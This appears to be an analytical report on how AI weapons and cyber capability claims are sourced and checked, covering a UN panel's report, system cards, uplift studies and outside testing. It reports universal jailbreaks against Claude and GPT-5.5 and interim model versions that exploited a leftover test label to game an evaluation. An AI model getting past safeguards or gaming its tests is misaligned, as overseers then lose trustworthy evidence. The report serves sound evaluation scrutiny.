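- Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.
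- It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times.
- A model turned publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

The panel gives no separate source for any of these, or for the newest models' score of 83.1% on CyberGym, where the previous generation scored 66.6%. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known vulnerability. Anthropic probably ran the test, since it controlled access to Mythos, but readers might assume that academics did because the panel calls CyberGym a standard academic benchmark.

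The panel does name a separate source, Mozilla, for its figures on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but by its own numbers the increase is at least 1,300%. Mozilla did not build the model and is well placed to count its own fixes.

OpenBSD's maintainers can confirm that the flaw Anthropic described was real, but not how many attempts the model made or how much help it had. Both matter to a government that wants to know what an attacker could do with the model.

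The panel's biology evidence is harder to trace, because the panel writes that "studies show" AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents without naming a study. AISI's protocol study would support the claim, while Active Site's main result would complicate it. The panel is cautious overall, immediately adding that scientists still understand the extent of the risk poorly. If a ministry quoted only the claim about expertise, it would omit that caution and reviewers would have no study to look up.

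The panel also mentions in the cyber passage that AI might help private actors with biological threats. It cites the update to the International AI Safety Report for this, so a reader who follows the citation reaches another review of the evidence.

The UN General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military matters, so the panel did not attempt a full weapons assessment. It treats malicious uses of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate where they concern the military. A government would find little in its report about other states' weapons programmes.

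### The main claims compared

The table shows what readers can learn about the source of each claim from the official document or statement itself.

| Claim | Source given | Who ran the test | Is this clear to readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025: models outperform experts on biology questions | AISI's own question set | AISI | Yes, but AISI does not name the models |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025: non-experts have 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol | AISI's internal study | AISI | Yes, but AISI does not give the number of participants |
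| AI Security Institute, October 2026: how well coding agents rebuild biology software | AISI's own paper | AISI, with a test it built with SecureBio | Yes |
| CAISI, 2025: a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests | CAISI's own evaluation | CAISI | Yes |
| MI5, October 2026: the danger is "not yet realised" | None | Unknown | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026: developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Developers' publications | The developers | Yes |
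| United Nations panel, 2026: Mythos found decades-old flaws, and new models scored 83.1% on CyberGym | Anthropic for the overall effort, none for these results | Probably Anthropic | Only partly |
| United Nations panel, 2026: Firefox security fixes rose to 423 a month | Mozilla | Mozilla, using AI models | Yes |
| United Nations panel, 2026: AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological agents | None | Unknown | No |

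These are prominent claims, not a random sample, so the table cannot show how often official reports restate company results.

### The Umeå critique

A week after the UN panel published its report, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised its use of evidence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems, but argued that its claims about AI's abilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". They objected that the panel had not explained how it corrected for this.

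One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The critics also complained that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests, but said this was not evidence that industry had captured the panel.

The critics' examples are benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. That estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems but does not sell them. The panel took its main benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group, and Scale AI, which runs a public leaderboard. These examples are not the critics' best evidence, because none of these organisations was grading its own model.

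Some outside evidence can still reasonably be called "developer-adjacent." METR depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and researchers move between testers and developers. In February 2026 Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at Scale AI, published a study with colleagues from universities and SecureBio on whether AI helps novices with computer-based biology tasks. He joined OpenAI in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. His move does not make the study wrong, but a reviewer who saw only his Scale AI affiliation would not know about it.

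The criticism is much more convincing for some of the panel's other claims. The panel wrote that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the panel seems to have applied one company's figure to developers in general. The panel cites two Anthropic pages for its claim that developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification. These pages may be good evidence of what Anthropic does, but they cannot show that no company has its thresholds verified externally.

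The cyber passage fits the critics' description best. The panel drew large conclusions from it, including that international governance has gaps and that the threat landscape is shifting. Most of the specific results behind those conclusions appear to come from the company that built the model.

AISI had published its own findings on Mythos in April, more than two months before the panel's report, but the report's cyber passage does not cite them. The panel therefore had a source other than Anthropic, even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. The panel also cited a 2026 paper in which Folkerts and colleagues measured AI agents' progress on multi-step cyberattacks, but only to show that tests are becoming more realistic.

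The critics are also right that the panel does not explain how it accounted for evidence coming from companies, including how much weight it gave Anthropic's results. It does suggest general improvements to testing, such as harder tasks, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release.

The panel was more careful elsewhere. In a footnote on the number of chatbot users, it named OpenAI as the source of one figure and warned that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. It also warned that companies may exaggerate what AI can do, especially when they blame it for layoffs. The panel could have added a similar note of a sentence or two to the cyber results.

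It is unclear whether the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has answered the critique. The panel released its report and accompanying material a week before the critique appeared. Its plans at that point included consultations and briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, but no account of how it weighs evidence from companies. It could include one in its next annual report.

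Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish how it assesses evidence and to state its confidence in each finding. Both would be useful in a national assessment too. A ministry that had to rely on a system card could say so beside the claim and lower its stated confidence. Reviewers would then not have to search the reference list to learn that the only evidence came from the developer.

### What citations cannot show

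A citation shows which evidence a government chose to name. Officials may have much better evidence that they cannot publish. CAISI's agreements, for instance, allow it to test models in classified settings. If American officials re-ran a company's biology test there and confirmed the result, they might still cite only the company's figure in public. Readers could then mistake a result the government had checked for one it had merely repeated.

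Some checks are missing from reports for more ordinary reasons. An official might ask a developer for its raw scores, find nothing wrong and not think to mention the check. The claim would then be a re-analysed result, but nobody outside the ministry could tell.

Citations can also make a government look more independent of developers than it was. When a report cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), readers cannot tell from the citation whether the developer supplied the most capable version of its model, or how long the testers had with it. AISI staff acknowledged some of these limits in an appendix, but only for their results as a whole, so readers cannot tell which limits applied to the model behind a particular result.

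Readers cannot use citations to find tests that a government decided not to publish. AISI used more kinds of test than it reported publicly. It had good reasons to keep some of them secret, but a less careful government could publish only its reassuring results, and every citation would still be correct. To detect this, international reviewers would have to ask for a list of every test the government had run or received, published or not.

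## How well developers' weapons tests support their conclusions

Developers' tests are good evidence that recent models know a great deal of biology that could be misused. They are weaker evidence for the reassuring finding that a model could not yet help somebody develop a new kind of weapon. The pass marks for that question are new and uncertain, where they exist at all, and the conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of the company's staff.

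### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. A ministry might shorten this to "Opus 5.5 cannot help anyone make a new biological weapon", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

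Anthropic has used many kinds of test to reach such findings. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and computer-based biology tasks. But in its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic justifies its finding by comparing the model with another, Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly across the company's tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

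Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) had come out only three weeks earlier. The comparison avoids repeating slow and expensive trials, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too. Anthropic reasoned the same way in July, when it assessed that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Yet it had described its June judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as much less clear than for previous models.

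Small differences can also add up. If five models in a row each scored 5% higher than the one before, the last would be 28% above the starting point, although no single step looked large. An occasional comparison with people who don't have the model would reveal the total increase.

Anthropic does not appear to decide whether a model passes CB-2 by a single score. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, the company has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026. Mythos Preview did so well on many tests that the results could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model, so Anthropic's conclusions involved judgement calls. Anthropic then updated its threshold for novel weapons in August. Mythos 5, from June, and Opus 5.5 were both described as below CB-2, but a reviewer would need to check whether that meant the same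 thing each time.

Staff also have to decide which weaknesses are disqualifying. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said the model checks its own work unproductively and tends to over-engineer. A skilled team might get around both problems by giving the model smaller tasks. Anthropic could reply that such a team already has the expertise that CB-2 is about. Both positions are reasonable, and a test score would not settle the disagreement. thezvi accepted the comparison with Mythos 5, as long as Opus 5's lower price and greater speed did not change the answer.

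### Same threshold, different safeguards

Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 different protections, although both are in the category "CB-1 but not CB-2". It released Opus 5 with the same ASL-3 safeguards and security measures as the older Opus 4.8, but gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards of Fable 5. Before Opus 5.5 received those safeguards, thezvi had asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5 did not.

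*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the expanded safeguards in August so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A ministry that repeated only the threshold would therefore leave out what protection the model had. It would also need to date any description of that protection, because a company can change its filters without releasing a new model.

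### The outside tests of Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. A hurried reader could mistake this for outside confirmation of the weapons finding.

METR (2026) tested whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, not whether it could help someone build weapons. METR used five tasks and had access over 10 business days. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In its own summary, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding on AI research, but not its finding on biology.

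Based on the published summary, the biological and chemical finding comes from the developer's own evaluation and has no outside confirmation. It may well be correct, but a state that repeated it would be giving its reviewers the developer's result restated, even if the launch announcement listed many outside testers.

### OpenAI's pass marks for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relies more on numerical marks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High for biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help creating known severe threats. It does not treat Astra as Critical, the level that covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering process without a human.

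OpenAI's levels resemble Anthropic's but are not equivalent. OpenAI defines its High level partly by who gets the help, while the short description of Anthropic's CB-1 mentions only the kind of weapon. An assessment that matched the two companies' models by threshold could easily mislead readers.

OpenAI used four question sets to decide whether to rate Astra High. For three of them, it set the threshold at roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert.

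| Questions | Pass mark | Basis for the mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 on virology troubleshooting | 31% | 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 on errors in published protocols | 54% | 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 on practical know-how | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

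OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four, but on the unadjusted scores it passed two. The difference comes from the 60 questions on practical know-how, where Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success because the model might have known the answer, and somebody might find a way past the refusal. The resulting score of 90% is a deliberately high estimate of what the model can do, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

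SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, instead leaves out refusals and scores the remaining answers. Astra scored 57.8% this way in SecureBio's own run. The same method would give about 60% on OpenAI's figures, so differences in the version tested or the set-up probably explain the remaining gap. A national assessment could quote 56%, 58% or 63% for the same model on the same questions, each from a legitimate source.

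The pass marks are imprecise. When 12 scientists take a test, the 80th percentile of their scores depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best, so a different 12 could easily produce a different mark. On the test that Astra failed, its adjusted score was about nine percentage points below the mark. The test had only 108 questions, so chance in which ones OpenAI included could just about account for that gap.

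A bigger problem is that the tests compare experts with a model working alone, while the High threshold concerns novices who have the model's help. Separate studies of the virology questions suggest that novices get much less out of a model than it can produce by itself. OpenAI acknowledges some of this uncertainty. It treats Astra as High as a precaution and accepts that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It also thinks two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the results to be informative.

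### The case that Astra is not Critical

To test Astra against the Critical threshold, OpenAI asked it to predict the results of biological experiments, mostly ones with unpublished data. OpenAI chose tasks that were not dangerous in themselves but required skills that might matter in designing a pathogen.

Astra missed all four marks. It came closest on a test of how well altered viral shells hold together, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. A simple method based on a freely available model scores 0.288. On two other tests, Astra scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 and 0.45 against a mark of 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against a mark of 9.40.

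OpenAI found the marks hard to set and calls them preliminary. To set them for three of the tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If OpenAI had set the mark for the viral-shell test at 0.5, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have crossed a Critical mark. The other results were further from their marks, so the overall finding does not depend on one close result.

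Refusals do not explain the low scores. On the three new tests, OpenAI also ran a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse, and this version did about as well as the ordinary one.

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. A result above the threshold is therefore strong evidence that the model has the tested skill, while a result below it leaves open whether a determined team could get the model over it.

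OpenAI is retiring two older tests for the same threshold, which is another reason for caution. Reassuring findings about earlier models rested partly on these tests, which OpenAI designed and no longer trusts. On one, Astra scored 0% where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A stronger model is unlikely to have lost the skill entirely, so the result probably has more to do with the test. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of the model had used a label left in the test's software to work out how many correct answers to look for. The other test scored designs using another AI model's predictions, and OpenAI worried that a high score might only reflect that model's mistakes.

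The part of the finding about chemical weapons has little direct support. OpenAI regards biological threats as potentially more severe, so it concentrates on biology tests and uses them to set the level for both biological and chemical threats. That may be a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for a government to state that Astra gives no serious help with chemical weapons.

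Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's biology finding on Astra. SecureBio tested versions of the model before release, including one that did not refuse requests, and OpenAI included the results in the model's card. This makes the finding easier to check than Anthropic's on Opus 5.5.

### Google's brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro

Reviewers can criticize OpenAI's marks because OpenAI published them. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Anthropic's long system card with Google's brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro, which withheld test results. Google may have run excellent tests, but a reviewer with only the overview could not ask whether 12 experts were enough or what happened to the refusals.

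If reviewers count visible flaws, developers have an incentive to publish less, because the one that publishes least will appear to have the fewest flaws. Reviewers would do better to count a missing pass mark as a flaw. The overview is from 2025, so it doesn't show what Google publishes about its current models.

thezvi has also called OpenAI's card for an earlier model thin. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi suggested that every developer should run every other developer's tests. Reviewers could then see how Opus 5.5 did against OpenAI's marks, or whether Astra had the weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying. Developers would have to share test material that they keep private, partly so that the answers don't end up in anyone's training data.

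### Two uplift studies with different answers

The choice of test can change a finding more than the choice of pass mark. Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biology relevant to weapons. One found no significant improvement, and the other found about a fourfold improvement.

Active Site's randomised laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, tested 153 novices. Of those with AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports modest gains in intermediate progress.

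The percentages are consistent with groups of 77 and 76 people. With groups that small and so few successes, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet to about six in favour of the models. The trial could have produced this result even if the models had nearly doubled the completion rate. It therefore found no significant uplift, but it did not show that the models provide none.

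Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Chan and colleagues report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. If that figure is a ratio of average scores, the internet group averaged at most about 24%, because a higher average would put the AI group above 100%. The large multiple may therefore reflect a low starting point. Because the tasks were all done on a computer, the result also cannot show that any participant could have physically carried out the work.

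The results are compatible because a person can know much more about what to do and still be unable to do it. The outcome measures also widen the gap between the results, because Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas the laboratory trial mainly measured whether participants completed the whole core sequence.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the sequence had five stages and novices with only the internet got through each one 58% of the time. About 6.6% would finish all five. If a model raised the success rate at every stage to 62%, about 9% would finish, or about two more people in a group of 77. A trial of this size would be very unlikely to detect that improvement.

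Earlier studies without laboratory work had also found that AI models gave little help. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In a RAND exercise, teams with and without models produced attack plans of similar viability. These studies used much older models, so the contrast with the fourfold result could come from better models, different tasks or both.

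Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. They want future studies to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and to report results by type of user. People with university-level biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Both 2026 studies recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about trained biologists with harmful intentions.

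Laboratory robots could also reduce the difference between computer work and laboratory work. In three checks for ABC-Bench, a set of tests, scripts written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a laboratory robot. A person using such a robot would need less manual skill but would still have to obtain the equipment and materials.

OpenAI's four question sets for Astra test what a model can answer, so they are closer to Zhang's tasks than to Hong's trial. A laboratory trial might have found that novices got no significant help from a model that beat most experts on virology questions. A government that writes "serious help" or "little help" has to specify what kind of work it means, and for whom.

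### Reviews of the companies' tests and frameworks

Outside reviewers have examined both the tests and developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set capability thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches one.

The main complaint about the tests is saturation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compared models' scores over time with those of human experts, using sources that included the system card for Claude Opus 4. Most public multiple-choice tests had saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by the time of the review. Epoch AI also suggested that one test was a poor measure of practical laboratory knowledge because its purpose was to help models "unlearn" hazardous information.

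The Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 322 questions in OpenAI's card, was an exception because models had not yet come close to a perfect score. Astra still hasn't, but it scores more than twice the experts' average of 22%, so even this test can no longer rule out that a model has expert knowledge. Developers need harder tests but have few established thresholds for them. OpenAI, for example, had difficulty setting its Critical thresholds.

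The research group SaferAI produced the most detailed review of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For each company on each criterion, the researchers published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

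Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one competitor already follows.

The best practices of all 12 companies combined scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas and the one that bears most on weapons findings. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. CB-2 has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot tell how much better a model would have to be for Anthropic to change its conclusion.

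Stelling and colleagues also found that companies leave themselves considerable discretion by using phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

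A score of 34% measures what a company has promised in writing, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. Their standard came from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the review. Companies could fairly object that they never agreed to this standard, but the full reasoning is public, so they can dispute any score they think is wrong. Anthropic's result predates the framework it adopted in February 2026.

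Other reviewers have used different methods. Stelling and colleagues mention the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six areas and covers much more than frameworks. They also describe a 2024 proposal to grade frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, which its designers did not apply to any company. International reviewers would have to adapt either scheme, because a developer with a good framework can still run a poor test of a particular model.

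### The developers' case

The best argument for relying on developers' evaluations is that developers have access to the model and the full record of its tests. OpenAI discovered the giveaway label in its own test by reading the model's transcripts. An outsider who received only the scores would probably have missed it. When a developer looks hard for its own mistakes and publishes them, its evaluation can be better than a rushed independent test.

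Developers also have good reason to keep some material private. A full transcript of a model helping with a dangerous task could itself be dangerous, and test questions soon lose their value once published. But these reasons do not justify withholding everything. OpenAI withheld the hazardous material but published its pass marks, the number of experts behind most of them, how it treated refusals, and several flaws in its tests. Any developer could probably do the same without helping an attacker.

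The companies can also point out that they have sometimes acted against their commercial interest when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help. OpenAI treats Astra as High even though one of its four tests indicated a lower level. Strict filters annoy paying customers who are doing legitimate work, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

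This caution applies mostly at the lower threshold, where a company in doubt assumes that its model is dangerous. Doubt has not had the same effect at the higher threshold. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 despite calling the judgement much less clear than before, although it added broader biological safeguards to Fable 5, the version for general use. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical on marks that it expects to revise. Both decisions may be right, but a government that wants to rely on them needs to ask first for the evidence behind the higher threshold, where a mistake would be most serious and the companies' own precautions protect it least.

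## What outside testers found on the same models

Outside bodies have tested several of the models that developers assessed, and have mostly agreed with the companies about how capable the American models are. They disagreed most clearly about safeguards and about claims that Chinese models match American ones. On safeguards, testers found serious weaknesses that a company had missed or underrated. Outsiders rarely repeat a developer's own weapons test, so agreement usually means that two different tests led to similar conclusions.

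### Tests of safeguards

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI and AISI examine their models and the systems that protect them. CAISI's work with OpenAI revealed two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit them. Researchers then combined the vulnerabilities with a known type of attack and took over another user's AI agent about half the time.

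The government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude, a single technique that gets past safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic redesigned its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw. AISI later found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI described this finding in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

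The testers found these problems partly because they had far more access than an ordinary user. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards, models without guardrails and internal policy guidance for the institute's 2025 work on biological misuse. But the two companies published the 2025 findings in their own blog posts, and a company is more likely to announce a flaw it has fixed than one it hasn't.

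SecureBio found a different kind of problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. The model has two protections against biological misuse, its training to refuse dangerous requests and the separate filters around it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of misuse when the filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

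With the full safeguards on, every version refused those requests throughout testing, so SecureBio did not find a way for the public to misuse the model. The weakness would have mattered if the filters had failed or somebody had switched them off, as Anthropic did with its bioweapon filters for some contractors.

SecureBio and OpenAI broadly agreed on the model's abilities. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump in biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the scores relevant to its High threshold fell slightly and those relevant to Critical rose slightly. OpenAI rated the model High for biology, as it had GPT-6 Astra.

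Even a correct result about safeguards can go out of date within weeks. SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, tests whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A chart in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. If a developer and an outside tester had tested that model two weeks apart, they could have reported very different results without either making a mistake.

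### Cyberattack tests of American models

AISI's tests partly supported Anthropic's fear that Claude Mythos Preview could break into networks, which was its reason for withholding the model from the public. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

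The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Its published tests support Anthropic's general warning, but they did not repeat the company's searches for old flaws in programs such as OpenBSD and so did not check those discoveries.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain that rise. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had failed to finish that one. A citation of "AISI's result for Mythos Preview" in a national assessment could therefore refer to either version.

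AISI's results also match OpenAI's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out a full attack on hardened targets on its own. AISI later built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. OpenAI had rated that model Critical for cyber security, so OpenAI and AISI also agree that it is much more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol.

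AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, and warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not show how the public versions would perform. The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These weaknesses make the two successes less impressive, but they do not help explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, so they do not undermine OpenAI's claim about that model.

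Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, also found a large gap between the two generations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

### Chinese models and their developers' claims

CAISI downloaded both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and compared its own results with what the developers had claimed.

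DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of this gap comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on a mathematics test. But it scored 44% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, and 32% on a set of cyber challenges, compared with 46%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the challenges.

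DeepSeek could therefore have reported every score accurately and still given a flattering picture. CAISI chose its overall set of tests before it had the results, so it is harder to accuse it of picking tests that made the model look bad. It also checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions. This is one of the few public examples of a developer's result being re-run, but the test has nothing to do with weapons.

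Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that it was probably the best freely downloadable model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. CAISI again reproduced some of the developer's results, this time on science and mathematics. It used a prompt from Z.ai for its main mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

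Z.ai had published nothing on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities or safeguards, so a government that relied on the company would have had no results to repeat. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence of weak safeguards, but they do not establish how much the model would help somebody make a weapon.

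Government testers can also get slightly different scores for the same model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models turn known software flaws into attacks. Later in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same test, without explaining the change. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%. A reviewer who compared that 32% with the earlier 21.4% would overstate Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

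The table shows who controlled access and publication in the main cases.

| Models and outside tester | Did the tester agree with the developer? | Who supplied the model? | Who published the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic products, CAISI and AISI, 2025 | No, the testers found serious flaws in safeguards | The developers | The developers, in blog posts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | Yes on biology, but it found a weak layer of safeguards | OpenAI | SecureBio |
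| Claude Mythos Preview, AISI | Broadly, using different tests | Anthropic | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI | Yes, using different tests | OpenAI | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | On a shared science test, but not overall | Nobody, CAISI could download it | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | Partly on coding, and Z.ai made no claims about cyber or safeguards | Nobody, CAISI could download it | CAISI |

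### How the set-up changes a score

Two tests that have nothing to do with weapons show how far a score can move while the model stays the same.

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to explore, work out what to do and do it efficiently. In September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it gave Astra 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management, the software that decides what a model keeps in view during a long session.

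Both scores are valid. The standard one is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do with tools built to suit it. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation mentions neither overall score, so a government that relied on it would not learn how much the set-up mattered.

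For a weapons assessment, the higher score is usually more relevant, because a serious attacker would use the best tools available. The same effect appears in cyber tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the software preserved important information during long sessions. In AISI's tests, raising the limit on tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so those results were not the most the models could achieve.

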